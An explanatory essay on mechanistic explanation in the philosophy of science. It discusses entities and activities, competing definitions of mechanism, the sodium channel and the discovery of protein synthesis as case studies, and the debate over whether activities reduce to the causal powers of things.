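# Entities and activities in mechanistic explanation

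## What is a mechanism, and what are its entities and activities?

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a group of things, called *entities*, whose *activities* are organised in a way that makes them responsible for a *phenomenon*. For example, the heart pumps blood because its chambers contract and its valves shut behind the blood. The chambers and valves are entities, contracting and shutting are activities, and the pumping is the phenomenon. Ions, proteins, neurons and whole organs are also entities. Activities are usually described with verbs, such as binding, opening, repelling and diffusing. A mechanistic explanation of a phenomenon describes the mechanism responsible for it.

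Biologists explained things this way long before philosophers of science paid much attention. For much of the twentieth century, the standard philosophical account was the covering-law model, also called the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists developed. On this model, an explanation is an argument whose premises include at least one law of nature and whose conclusion states the thing to be explained. But many good arguments of this form explain nothing. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. A falling barometer is a sound basis for predicting a storm but does not explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) attributes these failures to the model leaving out the causal structure that scientists look for when they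 build explanations.

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argue in *Explanation* (2005) that a regularity can describe what happens without explaining it, even if it deserves to be called a law. Their example is cellular respiration, in which cells harvest energy from food and store it in molecules of ATP. The ratio of oxygen use to ATP production is one to three. The explanation, they argue, is that the reaction that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water. They also searched journal article titles for "protein synthesis" together with "mechanism" and found 302, but found none when they searched with "law" instead.

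The philosophers who built an alternative mostly came from programmes in the history and philosophy of science at Chicago and Pittsburgh, and they worked from detailed case studies. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), Bechtel and Robert Richardson described how scientists take a system apart and assign tasks to its parts. Stuart Glennan explicitly defined a mechanism in 1996. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, drew their account from neurobiology and molecular biology. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, counts that paper among the most cited in the journal *Philosophy of Science*.

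The movement is called "new mechanism" to distinguish it from the seventeenth-century version, which Psillos and Ioannidis describe in *Mechanisms, Then and Now*. On the older view, every physical phenomenon results from the size, shape and motion of tiny particles in contact. Descartes explained burning as fire shaking the small parts of the wood loose from one another, and he explained the motion of the planets by whirlpools of invisible matter. The new mechanists do not restrict mechanisms to such interactions, so they also allow attraction at a distance and chemical bonding. They also differ from Wesley Salmon, who had revived causal explanation in the 1980s. According to the survey *Mechanisms*, Salmon treated a mechanism as a web of continuous physical processes, while the new mechanists treat it as a system of interacting parts.

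### Four definitions

In its first decade, this work focused largely on defining "mechanism". The table lists three influential early definitions and the "minimal" one that Glennan and others later proposed to capture what the rest had in common.

| Definition | What a mechanism consists of | What connects the components | What the mechanism must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennan (1996) | A complex system of parts | Interactions that follow direct causal laws | Produce a behaviour |
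| Machamer and colleagues (2000) | Entities and activities | Organisation that makes them productive | Bring about regular changes from a set-up to a termination condition |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) | A structure with component parts and component operations | Organisation of parts and operations | Perform a function, and so be responsible for one or more phenomena |
| Minimal definition | Entities (or parts) with their activities and interactions | Organisation | Be responsible for the phenomenon |

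Anyone who accepts Glennan's 1996 definition is committed to laws. Glennan held that a lower-level mechanism underlies each causal law, and so on down to the fundamental laws of physics. For him, an interaction occurs when a change in one part brings about a change in another. Machamer and colleagues objected that their biological cases rarely involve direct causal laws. For instance, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. By 2002, Glennan himself had replaced "laws" with the weaker requirement that the interactions follow generalisations which stay true when someone changes the parts.

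The 2000 definition gives activities the same status as entities. It also includes a beginning, an end and an unbroken chain between them, which Machamer and colleagues call *productive continuity*. In a mechanism written as A→B→C, the continuity lies in the arrows, each of which stands for an activity. If nobody can supply a verb for an arrow, the explanation has a gap there.

Five years later Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that talk of start and finish encourages people to think of mechanisms as linear, when most biological mechanisms respond continuously to the larger systems around them. They also preferred the word "operation" to "activity" because it draws attention to the thing acted on, as when an enzyme operates *on* a substrate. Unlike the others, their definition requires a mechanism to perform a function, which excludes many things that look like mechanisms but serve no purpose.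 The greenhouse effect, for example, has parts (the sun, the Earth, the gases of the atmosphere) that radiate, absorb and trap heat, but it is implausible to call warming the planet the *function* of this arrangement.

The minimal definition therefore leaves out function, and it also leaves out the word "regular". Machamer and colleagues used "regular" to mean that a mechanism works in the same way, always or for the most part, under the same conditions. Several philosophers, including Machamer himself according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that a mechanism might work only occasionally, or only once. For example, the chain of failures that sank a particular ship has entities, activities and organisation, and it caused the sinking even if nothing like it ever happens again. Regularity matters a great deal for *discovering* mechanisms, since scientists can hardly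 experiment on something that never recurs, but this is no reason to include it in the definition of a mechanism.

The minimal definition is so broad that it is vague. "Responsible for", "activity" and "organised" can each be read strictly or loosely, so two people may accept the definition while disagreeing about nearly everything that underlies it. Psillos and Ioannidis think it still involves too much metaphysics. They propose a "truly minimal" view on which a mechanism is just a causal pathway to some effect, with no commitment about what sorts of thing the pathway contains.

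### A worked example: the sodium channel

A neuron at rest is electrically polarised, meaning that the fluid inside its membrane is negative relative to the fluid outside, by about 70 thousandths of a volt (−70 mV). When a nerve impulse travels down the axon, the cell's long output fibre, to the terminal where the cell passes its signal on, the voltage across the membrane there rises to about +50 mV. This rise is *depolarisation*, the phenomenon that Machamer and colleagues analyse in detail.

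Machamer and colleagues begin with the set-up conditions. The entities are the membrane, the sodium ions on either side of it, and the sodium channel, a protein that spans the membrane. The relevant properties of the ions are their positive charge and their higher concentration outside the cell than inside. One part of the channel, a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein (an alpha helix) with evenly spaced, positively charged amino acids, serves as the voltage gate. Another part, a hairpin bend with its own pattern of charges, will line the pore. Position and orientation also matter, since a channel that did not cross the membrane could not let ions through. So do temperature, acidity and the absence of interfering drugs. A wave of depolarisation is already spreading along the axon. Scientists treat this wave as part of the starting state, although it has earlier causes. Machamer and colleagues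 avoid calling all these conditions "input", because most of them, such as the charge on the helix, are part of the mechanism and never enter it from outside.

Four activities follow.

1. The spreading depolarisation *repels* the positive charges on the helix.
2. The helix *rotates* about its axis, and this *opens* a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein *bends*, which *moves* the hairpins into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium.
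4. Sodium ions *move* through the pore into the cell, by diffusion (they are crowded outside and sparse inside) and by electrical attraction (the inside is still negative).

At each step a property of an entity makes the activity possible. Nothing would repel an uncharged helix, and sodium would not diffuse inwards if its concentration were equal on both sides. The steps are numbered for convenience, but the process is continuous.

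The termination condition is a raised concentration of sodium inside the terminal and the matching rise in voltage. The cell remains active after this point: sodium channels shut off within a few milliseconds of opening (Catterall 2023, *Voltage gated sodium and calcium channels*), and potassium channels then bring the voltage back down. Biologists choose this endpoint because they treat the depolarisation of the terminal as a single process and want to know how it comes about. Someone interested in the whole impulse would choose a later one.

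The description also stops at repelling, rotating and diffusing, and does not cover the quantum mechanics of charge. Machamer and colleagues call this *bottoming out*. Members of every field accept some entities and activities without further explanation, and the level at which they stop differs from field to field and can change.

Physiologists have since revised several of the steps. Heiss and Flucher (2025), in *Voltage-sensing domains*, judge the "sliding helix" model the best supported. In this model, the negative interior of a resting cell *pulls* the charged helix inwards. Depolarisation releases the pull, the helix slides outwards, and a short linker passes the movement on to the gate of the pore. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* reports that the helix in a bacterial sodium channel travels about 11.5 ångströms (a little over a billionth of a metre)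 between its active and resting positions, with a significant rotation on the way. The human channel has four of these helices, and *Ca2+-dependent modulation of voltage-gated myocyte sodium channels* attributes the opening of the pore to three of them. Catterall places selectivity in loops that line the outer end of the pore, which seems to leave no role for a hairpin that swings in as the channel opens. Nearly every entity in the older description remains in the newer one, and the revisions are mostly to the activities.

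The example is also idealised in that real nerve terminals vary, as *Functions of Presynaptic Voltage-gated Calcium Channels* describes. At the calyx of Held, a very large terminal in the brainstem, the resting voltage is nearer −80 mV, and the terminal itself has no sodium channels; they cluster in the last stretch of axon before it. These differences limit the scope of the 2000 account but don't make it wrong. Machamer and colleagues would call it a *mechanism schema*, an abstract description of a type of mechanism whose details one fills in for a given cell, which for some cells will include changing where the parts are located.

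### What persists and what takes time

The difference between the nouns and the verbs in this example corresponds to an older distinction in metaphysics, between continuants and occurrents. A *continuant* is wholly present at every moment it exists, while an *occurrent* is spread out over time and has earlier and later parts. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, classes entities as continuants and activities as occurrents. A calcium ion in a muscle fibre is wholly present now, and does not consist of today's ion plus the ion of two days ago. The binding of a molecule to a calcium pump starts with a collision and continues with the forming of chemical bonds, so it is not wholly present at any instant.

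Activities have features that entities lack, such as a rate, a duration and an order of phases. A perfect snapshot of the sodium channel would show every entity in it but no complete activity. Textbook diagrams therefore represent the entities as shapes and the activities as labelled arrows.

Kaiser also concludes that an ability is never a component of a mechanism, because an activity is something that actually happens. A muscle cell's internal store can release calcium at any time, but only the release itself is part of the mechanism of contraction. An entity can be idle most of the time, as long as it takes part in some activity at least once while the mechanism runs. It can also take part passively, as a gene does when an enzyme transcribes it. "Interaction" now usually means any activity with more than one participant.

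Machamer and colleagues describe activities as the producers of change. Kaiser agrees that activities are types of cause, but denies that an activity must involve a change in the things engaged in it. During a nerve impulse, for example, some channels have to *stay* open for a while. Staying open takes time and the impulse depends on it, so it is arguably a component of the mechanism, even though the channel does not change while open. One could reply that the change occurs in the ions that pass through. Either way, "activity" is a technical term here, and it covers some cases in which an entity appears to be doing nothing.

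### Causing a phenomenon and making it up

The phrase "responsible for" in the minimal definition is deliberately ambiguous. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich gives the rough consensus that a mechanism may produce, underlie or maintain a phenomenon. The first two verbs correspond to a distinction Salmon drew in 1984 between *etiological* explanations, which give the causes that led up to a phenomenon, and *constitutive* explanations, which describe what goes on inside it while it happens. For example, when a balloon expands as the air around it warms, an etiological explanation cites the rise in temperature that caused the expansion. A constitutive explanation describes how the molecules inside move faster and together strike the balloon's skin with more force.

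The sodium channel illustrates both kinds of explanation. The wave of depolarisation coming down the axon causes the channel to open. The sliding of the helices and the shifting of the gate together make up the opening, so they do not cause it in the same sense. A cause normally comes before its effect and is distinct from it, whereas the parts of a mechanism work during the phenomenon and within it. The kind of explanation depends on the phenomenon being explained. The channel's activities produce the raised voltage at the end, but they make up the terminal's *depolarising*, which is the whole process from start to finish.

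Constitution also gives mechanisms their levels. Sodium channel activation is a component of depolarisation, which is a component of chemical transmission between neurons, which is a component of most of what the brain does. Each of these is an activity of a larger whole and has a mechanism of its own. Salmon said little about constitution, but the new mechanists made it one of their main subjects.

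Almost everyone in this debate now grants that a description of a mechanism will mention both entities and activities, but they disagree about whether both are fundamental. According to *substantivalism*, mechanisms consist only of entities and their properties, and talk of activities reduces to talk of these. According to *process ontology*, processes are fundamental, and the things that seem to engage in them are stable patterns of process. According to *dualism*, the position of Machamer and colleagues, mechanisms need both entities and activities, and neither reduces to the other.

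## Why describe a mechanism by what its parts do?

Machamer and colleagues admit that dualism has a drawback, because it adds a basic kind of thing and philosophers prefer, other things being equal, to explain the world with fewer. They justify the addition with three arguments. The *ontic* argument is that mechanisms themselves do things, so a list of parts, properties and changes of state is incomplete. The *descriptive* argument is that scientists describe mechanisms with verbs and look for activities. The *epistemic* argument is that activities make a phenomenon intelligible. One can accept some of these arguments without the others. For example, scientists might find it useful to think in terms of activities even if the world contains only things and their properties.

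### What a list of states leaves out

For a substantivalist, a complete record of the properties of every part of a mechanism at every moment would leave out nothing about the mechanism. On this view, "the neurotransmitter binds to the receptor" is shorthand for a stretch of the record in which a signalling molecule is first separate from a protein on the next neuron and then attached to it. Machamer and colleagues call such descriptions "artificial and impoverished" because they give one state after another without showing how each produces the next. They make the same complaint about Glennan's early notion of an interaction, in which a change in one part brings about a change in another, because it leaves "brings about" unexplained.

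Neuroscience offers a real case that comes close to such a record. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, discusses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse in the giant axon of the squid. In slightly simplified notation, the part of the electric current that sodium carries is

G × m³ × h × (V − E)

Here G is the membrane's greatest possible conductance for sodium, V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which as much sodium would leave the cell as enter it. The numbers m and h change with voltage and time. The full set of equations predicts the size, shape and speed of the impulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations were only an empirical description. They pictured m³h as the probability that three particles have moved into place in the membrane and no other particle is blocking the way. But they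 had used two variables instead of one to make the curves easier to fit, and they thought that quite different equations would probably have predicted the data just as well. Craver concludes that the equations alone do not explain the impulse, because they do not show how the membrane changes its permeability.

So an exact account of changing states can fail to explain. It is less clear whether Hodgkin and Huxley's account failed because it lacked activities, since it also lacked an entity, the channel, which nobody had yet identified. A substantivalist can say they needed a protein with the right properties.

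Machamer and colleagues also cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that "cause" is a very general word, which means something definite only when a more specific verb fills it out, such as "scrape", "push" or "burn". They conclude that activities are types of cause and that objects are causes only in a derivative sense. Penicillin, for example, is a cause of recovery from pneumonia only because of what it does in the body.

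This is why the arrows in A→B→C matter so much to them. An arrow without a verb shows only that B follows A. A law that B always follows A would not explain how A produces B because, on their view, the activity is the reason the regularity holds.

James Tabery sharpened the objection to Glennan by arguing that the "bringing about" in an interaction is a black box that only an activity can open. Kaiser counters with Torres's reply that black boxes are for scientists to open in the laboratory and are not a defect in a philosopher's definition. Torres seems right that no one could learn from a definition how calcium gets out of its store in a muscle cell. But the disagreement returns once scientists have an answer. If they find that a pore opens and the ions stream out, a dualist will take this as a description of activities, while a substantivalist will take it as a finer-grained series of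 changes in properties.

The same emphasis on doing leads Machamer and colleagues to define a function as an activity considered as a contribution to some mechanism that people regard as important. They would rather say that the function of the heart is *to pump* blood, and so deliver oxygen to the body, than that the heart *has* the function of pumping blood. The second phrasing, though common, treats the function as a property of the heart, like its weight. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but the sound contributes nothing to the circulation and so is not a function in that context.

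Broken parts are awkward for the view that a part's function is an activity. A stopped heart is failing to perform its function, but it is not engaged in any activity. The natural reply is that the function belongs to hearts as a type. It is what hearts do in working circulatory systems, and the stopped heart is faulty by comparison. However, this reply comes close to giving the heart a capacity that it has even when idle, which is a way of talking that the view was meant to avoid.

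### Three claims inside dualism

Saying that mechanisms have two sorts of component does not make anyone a dualist. Glennan's early account had parts and interactions, so it also had two. Kaiser identifies three stronger claims that separate dualism from it:

- *Irreducibility*: entities and activities are distinct kinds, because activities do not reduce to the properties of entities.
- *Interdependency*: in a mechanism, entities and activities always exist together and determine each other.
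- *Parity*: neither is more fundamental than the other.

Interdependency is the easiest to accept, and the sodium channel has already illustrated it. It also helps researchers, who can look for entities capable of the kind of activity a mechanism needs, or ask what an entity they have found can do.

Kaiser thinks parity follows from the other two claims. Glennan later accepted activities and their interdependence with entities, but he still denies that they are distinct kinds, because he thinks two things that depend on each other so thoroughly cannot be distinct. This does not seem to follow, since every sale needs a buyer and a seller, but buying is not a form of selling. Kaiser's own criticism is that if activities are only changes in the properties of entities, as Glennan seems to allow, it is hard to see how activities and entities could be on a par.

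Dualism therefore depends on the claim of irreducibility, which its opponents reject. For instance, Piccinini (2017) holds in *Activities are Manifestations of Causal Powers* that entities and their properties suffice if those properties include causal powers.

### How cells put amino acids in order

The descriptive argument starts from the way biologists talk and draw. Machamer and colleagues reproduce a textbook diagram of the synapse in which the arrows are labelled "transport", "storage", "insertion", "diffusion" and so on. Vocabulary alone is weak evidence, since people also say that the sun rises even though they know the earth is turning. The argument would be stronger if biologists searched for missing activities as they search for missing entities, and the main evidence that they do is the discovery of how cells make proteins.

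Proteins are chains of amino acids. There are twenty kinds of amino acid, and their order determines which protein the chain is. To make a protein, a cell has to join amino acids and put them in the right order.

In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis. In it, ATP supplies the energy, and the amino acids join at the microsomes, small cell particles that contain RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Nothing in the diagram puts the amino acids in order. In a 1999 letter, Zamecnik told Machamer and colleagues that his group had been aware since 1944 that DNA needed a role. But they could be aware of this without knowing what DNA did.

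In 1954 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow to propose an activity that would put amino acids in order. He suggested that RNA has holes along its length, each shaped by the bases around it (RNA's four chemical "letters") to fit one kind of amino acid. The amino acids would drop into their holes, and neighbours would then bond to form the chain. The order of the bases would therefore determine the order of the amino acids.

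Machamer and colleagues say this scheme failed because of a finding that Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin published in 1958. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, the particles within the microsomes where proteins form. The bases in DNA differ greatly between species, but those in ribosomal RNA differ very little. Ribosomal RNA was therefore unlikely to have enough differently shaped holes to produce so many different proteins.

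This is a good argument, but it shows less about activities than they suggest. Ribosomal RNA would be just as unsuitable as a template if the bases selected amino acids in some other way. The finding counts against an entity, the RNA that most people had taken for the template, but not against the activity of shape-fitting.

Shape-fitting had already run into chemical problems. In his Nobel lecture, *The involvement of RNA in the synthesis of proteins*, Watson (1962) recalled that he and Leslie Orgel spent a frustrating autumn in 1954 trying to construct RNA with suitable cavities. Even when they ignored the backbone that holds the bases together, they found no cavity that would reliably distinguish valine from isoleucine, two amino acids that differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogens.

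Crick came to the same view at about the same time. *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) quotes a note that he circulated in early 1955: "Where are the knobby hydrophobic surfaces to distinguish valine from leucine and isoleucine?" Crick pointed out that DNA does have a specific pattern of sites for hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold its two strands together. So he replaced the activity of amino acids fitting against the template with hydrogen bonding. In his scheme, an enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which forms hydrogen bonds with the matching bases on the template. This new activity required new entities: some twenty kinds of adaptor and twenty enzymes to attach the amino acids to them.

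The template turned out to be messenger RNA, a short-lived copy of a stretch of DNA. Watson describes the experiment that Sydney Brenner and François Jacob did in Matthew Meselson's laboratory in June 1960. They grew bacteria on heavy isotopes, moved them to an ordinary medium and infected them with a virus. Most of the new viral RNA attached to heavy ribosomes, which the bacteria had made before the infection. A ribosome can therefore work from instructions that arrive after it is made. A year later Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added an artificial RNA with only one kind of base to a bacterial extract, and the extract produced a chain of only one amino acid, phenylalanine.

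By December 1962, when Watson gave his lecture, biologists had identified the main entities: messenger RNA, ribosomes and the adaptors, now called transfer RNA. They were less sure of the activities. Watson wrote that specific hydrogen bonds must form between the messenger and the transfer RNA, but he listed as an open question whether these were the base pairs familiar from DNA. He also inferred that the messenger must move across the ribosome if the ribosome has only one site where the chain grows, but he could not say how. This is the best evidence in the episode for the descriptive argument, because biologists had a nearly complete list of the participants and still thought they had to find out what the participants did to one another.

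Machamer and colleagues also use Crick to show that thinking about an activity can lead a scientist to an entity. According to Fry's history, though, Mahlon Hoagland and Zamecnik found transfer RNA by experiment, without a guiding theory or any knowledge of adaptors. Hoagland learned of Crick's idea from Watson only at the end of 1956, and Fry finds no record that anyone had tried to test it. When Crick heard about transfer RNA, he did not accept it as his adaptor. He had expected adaptors of three bases or a few more, and transfer RNA had about sixty, so he supposed that enzymes cut it into smaller pieces. In late 1960 Hoagland and a colleague reported that they could find no such pieces. Crick had started from the right activity and correctly predicted that adaptors exist, but he was wrong about what they were like.

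Kaiser has a more general doubt about the descriptive argument. She argues that to say scientists study activities is already to interpret their work, and that there might be equally good reasons to say they study objects, their properties and how those properties change over time.

One of Hoagland's experiments, which Fry recounts, can be described by either properties or activities. Hoagland attached radioactive amino acids to transfer RNA, added microsomes, and found that most of the radioactivity soon moved to protein. He measured a property, radioactivity, first in the RNA and later in the protein, but he reported an activity, the transfer of amino acids from one to the other. He had reason to use the stronger description, because the mixture also contained a large excess of ordinary amino acid. If the radioactive amino acids had come loose on the way, this excess would have diluted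 them, and much less radioactivity would have reached the protein. The verb "transfer" therefore conveys more information than the two measurements, but a substantivalist can convey the same information by adding that the amino acid was never free.

The protein case supports interdependency better than it supports irreducibility. Crick's question about knobby surfaces is about properties. He gave up shape-fitting and chose hydrogen bonding because nucleic acids have the properties needed for hydrogen bonding but lack those needed for shape-fitting. He reasoned back and forth between what the molecules are like and what they can do, without needing to decide whether one reduces to the other.

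### Sketches and schemas

Machamer and colleagues call Zamecnik's diagram a *sketch*, a description of a mechanism with gaps that nobody can yet fill. A *schema* may leave out just as much detail, but people in the field know how to supply it. The standard example of a schema is DNA → RNA → protein, where the first arrow stands for transcription and the second for translation. A biologist can replace each arrow with a long series of known activities and apply the result to a particular gene.

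Equally abstract schemas can differ in how widely they apply. DNA → RNA → protein holds for nearly all life on Earth. The schema is RNA → protein for some RNA viruses and RNA → DNA → RNA → protein for retroviruses. These two are no more detailed than the first, but they cover far fewer cases.

Schemas also help with prediction and repair. Given the order of the bases in a gene, a biologist can use the schema to predict the order of the amino acids in the protein and, if the prediction fails, look for the stage at fault. Darden and Craver, in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, describe how researchers closed the gaps in this case by filling roles in an overall framework and by reasoning forwards and backwards along the chain from what they knew about types of entities and their activities.

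The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the difference between sketches and schemas is always a matter of degree. Craver places sketches at one end of a continuum and an ideally complete description at the other, though that description would be too long to enlighten anyone. A complete description can also be false. Watson's scheme, unlike Zamecnik's, had an activity for every step, but the crucial activity was wrong.

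### Where the explanation stops

The epistemic argument relies on the idea of bottoming out. According to Machamer and colleagues, a description makes a phenomenon intelligible by showing how entities and activities that a field already accepts could produce it. Descriptions bottom out at different levels even within one field. Some neurobiologists stop at the behaviour of whole organisms and others at molecules. Machamer and colleagues identify four kinds of bottom-level activity in molecular biology and molecular neurobiology.

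| Kind of activity | Examples | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Geometrico-mechanical | Fitting, turning, opening, bending, pushing | A neurotransmitter fits into its receptor |
| Electro-chemical | Attracting, repelling, bonding, breaking | Strong bonds form between the amino acids of a protein |
| Energetic | Diffusing | A substance crosses a membrane to the side where it is scarcer |
| Electro-magnetic | Conducting | A nerve cell conducts an electrical impulse |

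Many activities belong to more than one kind. When an enzyme docks with the molecule it acts on, their shapes must match, but mechanical stresses and chemical attractions are also involved. The sodium channel likewise combines attraction and repulsion with turning and diffusing. Watson's holes were a mainly geometrico-mechanical way of ordering amino acids, while Crick's hydrogen bonds were electro-chemical.

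The list of activities has grown over time. Galileo modelled his explanations on the simple machines of Archimedes, which gave seventeenth-century mechanists the geometrico-mechanical activities. Chemists and students of electricity added others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and energy gained new emphasis in the nineteenth. Machamer and colleagues expect scientists to discover more.

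Molecular biologists cared about where their explanations stopped. Watson recalls that before 1953, the physicist Pascual Jordan and others had suggested that genes copy themselves through undiscovered long-range forces arising from quantum mechanics. The chemist Linus Pauling insisted that known short-range forces between matching surfaces were enough. The double helix supported Pauling, and Watson described his relief that it allowed a copying mechanism with "thoroughly understood conventional chemical forces". At the end of the lecture, he said that the most satisfying thing about protein synthesis was that every step would turn out to involve forces of this kind. This is the sort of satisfaction that the epistemic argument describes, although "forces" is a noun that a substantivalist can also use.

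Machamer and colleagues think that one activity is a better stopping point than another because of what each field has historically come to find unproblematic, not because of logic. They also suggest, without arguing for it, that activities are intelligible to people through bodily experience. People see things move and collide, and they feel themselves push, pull and turn. Experiences of emotion may even make attraction and repulsion intelligible. If so, familiarity is a poor guide to truth. A small child can drop an object into a hole of the right shape, and nobody has ever felt a hydrogen bond, but cells order amino acids using hydrogen bonds rather than holes that fit them.

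### An explanation can be intelligible and false

Machamer and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that the holes scheme makes protein synthesis intelligible even though it is incorrect, and that the same is true of the idea that nerves conduct signals by vibrating internally. In their view, a description makes a phenomenon intelligible by the way it connects activities to that phenomenon, whether or not those activities occur.

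The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists correctness and intelligibility as separate norms of explanation. It distinguishes a *how-possibly* schema, which describes how entities and activities might produce a phenomenon, from a *how-actually-enough* schema, which describes how they do produce it, as accurately as the purpose requires. In 2000 Machamer, Darden and Craver were willing to call the holes scheme an explanation, though an incorrect one. Craver later took a stricter view. He argues that how-possibly models are useful for mapping out the possibilities but are not adequate explanations, because the components in an explanation must correspond to those of the real mechanism.

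Gamow's original scheme shows how persuasive a false mechanism can be. He placed the holes in DNA itself, as diamond-shaped gaps between neighbouring base pairs. By Fry's account, three of the four bases around each gap determined its contour, which allowed exactly twenty different contours, one for each amino acid. Because Gamow specified what the bases did, Crick could test the scheme. Each base pair bordered two gaps and so helped determine two neighbouring amino acids, which meant that some amino acids could never sit side by side. Crick checked this against the few protein sequences that Frederick Sanger had determined and concluded that the code probably did not overlap in this way.

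Kaiser reports Stathis Psillos's objection to the epistemic argument, that how people understand the world has no bearing on what it contains. She grants that talk of activities is easier to follow than talk of properties or dispositions, and replies that a metaphysics of science should pay attention to how scientists come to know things. That is reasonable advice about where to look for evidence. But if a false description in terms of activities can be as intelligible as a true one, intelligibility is at most a reason to describe mechanisms in terms of activities, and does not show that activities are a basic kind of thing.

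### Verbs that hide ignorance

Every arrow in an explanation of the form A→B→C should have a verb, but adding one doesn't always make the explanation complete. Craver warns against *filler terms* such as "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent", which often indicate that some activity takes place without specifying which. "Regulates" may be another. A protein that regulates a gene might block the enzyme that copies the gene, help that enzyme to attach, or change how tightly the DNA is packed, and the word "regulates" doesn't distinguish between these.

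Craver accepts placeholder words when everyone knows that they are placeholders, or when a specialist could replace them with something specific, as is now the case for "coding" in DNA. He thinks they do harm when people forget that the word was provisional and so have what he calls an "illusion of understanding".

Filler terms can be hard to tell from activities at which a field legitimately bottoms out, since in both cases the explanation stops at a verb. One difference is how much the verb rules out. Diffusing substances move from higher to lower concentration, and faster at higher temperatures, so a biologist who proposes diffusion can turn out to be wrong, whereas "processing" is compatible with almost anything. Another difference is that physicists can say much more about diffusion, even if biologists do not need them to, but nobody can yet say more about what a filler term stands for.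 Both tests go beyond what Machamer and colleagues offer. If an activity counts as a stopping point simply because a field has come to find it unproblematic, then a field could make its phenomena intelligible just by growing comfortable with a filler term.

Nouns can also be fillers. According to Craver, "channel" was once a filler for whatever let ions through the membrane. At the yearly meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to declare first that it implied nothing about mechanism. Biochemists have since isolated and sequenced the channel proteins, and researchers have learned a great deal about how they open and close, so the word now refers to an entity whose activities they can describe.

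## Are activities anything more than the powers of things?

Table salt dissolves when stirred into water. Salt is a lattice of positive sodium ions and negative chloride ions. A water molecule is slightly negative at its oxygen end and slightly positive at its hydrogen end, so the oxygen ends turn towards the sodium and the hydrogen ends towards the chloride. The ions leave the crystal a few at a time, each surrounded by water molecules. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute over activities accept this chemistry but disagree about which of four ways of describing it is basic.

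| Vocabulary | How it describes the salt dissolving | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Change of properties | The ions are next to one another in a crystal, and later they are scattered through the water | Things and their properties at different times |
| Interaction | A change in the position of the water molecules brings about a change in the position of the ions | The same, plus a relation of bringing about |
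| Capacity | Water can dissolve salt, salt can dissolve in water, and both exercise these capacities when they meet | Things and their capacities |
| Activity | Water molecules attract the ions, pull them loose and surround them | Things and what they do |

A dualist thinks that redescribing an activity in terms of changing properties, interactions or capacities loses something, but a substantivalist denies this. A record of changing properties is the weakest of the substantivalist's three options, because it is open to the complaint that it leaves out how one state produces the next. Interactions and capacities are both attempts to improve on it.

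### Interactions, and activities with one participant

Glennan's early account described mechanisms in terms of interactions, and Machamer and colleagues complained that this leaves "brings about" unexplained. Tabery (2004), in *Synthesizing Activities and Interactions in the Concept of a Mechanism*, argued that the two accounts do not really conflict, because each emphasises what the other lacks. An interaction needs an activity to explain how one change brings about another. In the case of salt, "attracting" would explain how the arriving water molecules cause the ions to leave. An activity also needs an interaction, since on Tabery's view it is productive only if more than one entity takes part.

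Torres's reply, that opening black boxes is a job for the laboratory, answers the first half of this proposal, and Kaiser disputes the second. She thinks that some activities, such as a protein changing its shape, a chemical bond breaking, or a cell closing a pore in a leaf, clearly have only one participant. Tabery answers that the parts of the protein interact with one another while it changes shape. Kaiser accepts this, but replies that nothing besides the protein takes part, which was all she claimed. She also reports Melinda Fagan's view that the components of mechanisms always act jointly as a complex, and finds no argument for it.

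Kaiser is right about how to count, but her examples are less clear than they seem, since a bond holds two atoms together and the leaf cell closes the pore by losing water to its surroundings. The decay of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is a better example. A muon has no known parts, and it decays after about two millionths of a second on average, without anything setting it off. Saying that it interacts with the fields through which it decays would stretch "interaction" well beyond Glennan's definition, which requires a change in one part to bring about a change in another. So interactions cannot replace activities in every case, although they may be enough for most of biology.

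### Powers and their partners

The substantivalist can also appeal to capacities. Machamer and colleagues cite Nancy Cartwright as someone who speaks of entities with capacities. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), Cartwright argues that "aspirin relieves headaches" attributes to aspirin a fairly stable capacity, which the drug keeps from one situation to another and which takes effect when circumstances allow. On her view, the sentence does not report a regularity, since aspirin often fails. Philosophers also call capacities "powers" or "dispositions", and the differences between these words do not matter here.

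A substantivalist can use capacities to answer the complaint that bare lists of states leave out production. The initial state of the glass then includes what the water can do to the salt, as well as where everything is, and those powers produce the change.

Piccinini reduces activities entirely to manifestations of causal powers, which he counts among an entity's properties. A power manifests itself when it encounters a suitable partner. For example, water's power to dissolve things manifests itself when the water encounters something soluble, and the activity of dissolving is this manifestation. The muon is awkward for this account too, since it seems to decay without a partner, but Piccinini could allow that a few powers don't need one.

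In *Mechanistic Causation*, Psillos and Ioannidis (2019) argue against Glennan, who by then had accepted activities. Water can dissolve salt but not iron, so what a thing can do depends on what kind of thing it is. Anyone who believes in powers should therefore say that the powers produce the change and that the activity is only their manifestation. Activities, they write, "do not produce anything; they are the productions (of effects)". When salt dissolves, the water exercises an active power and the salt a passive one. The dissolving consists in the changes in the salt, so it does not act on the salt or produce those changes. Similarly, scraping the skin off a carrot is the removal of the skin, so it cannot cause the removal.

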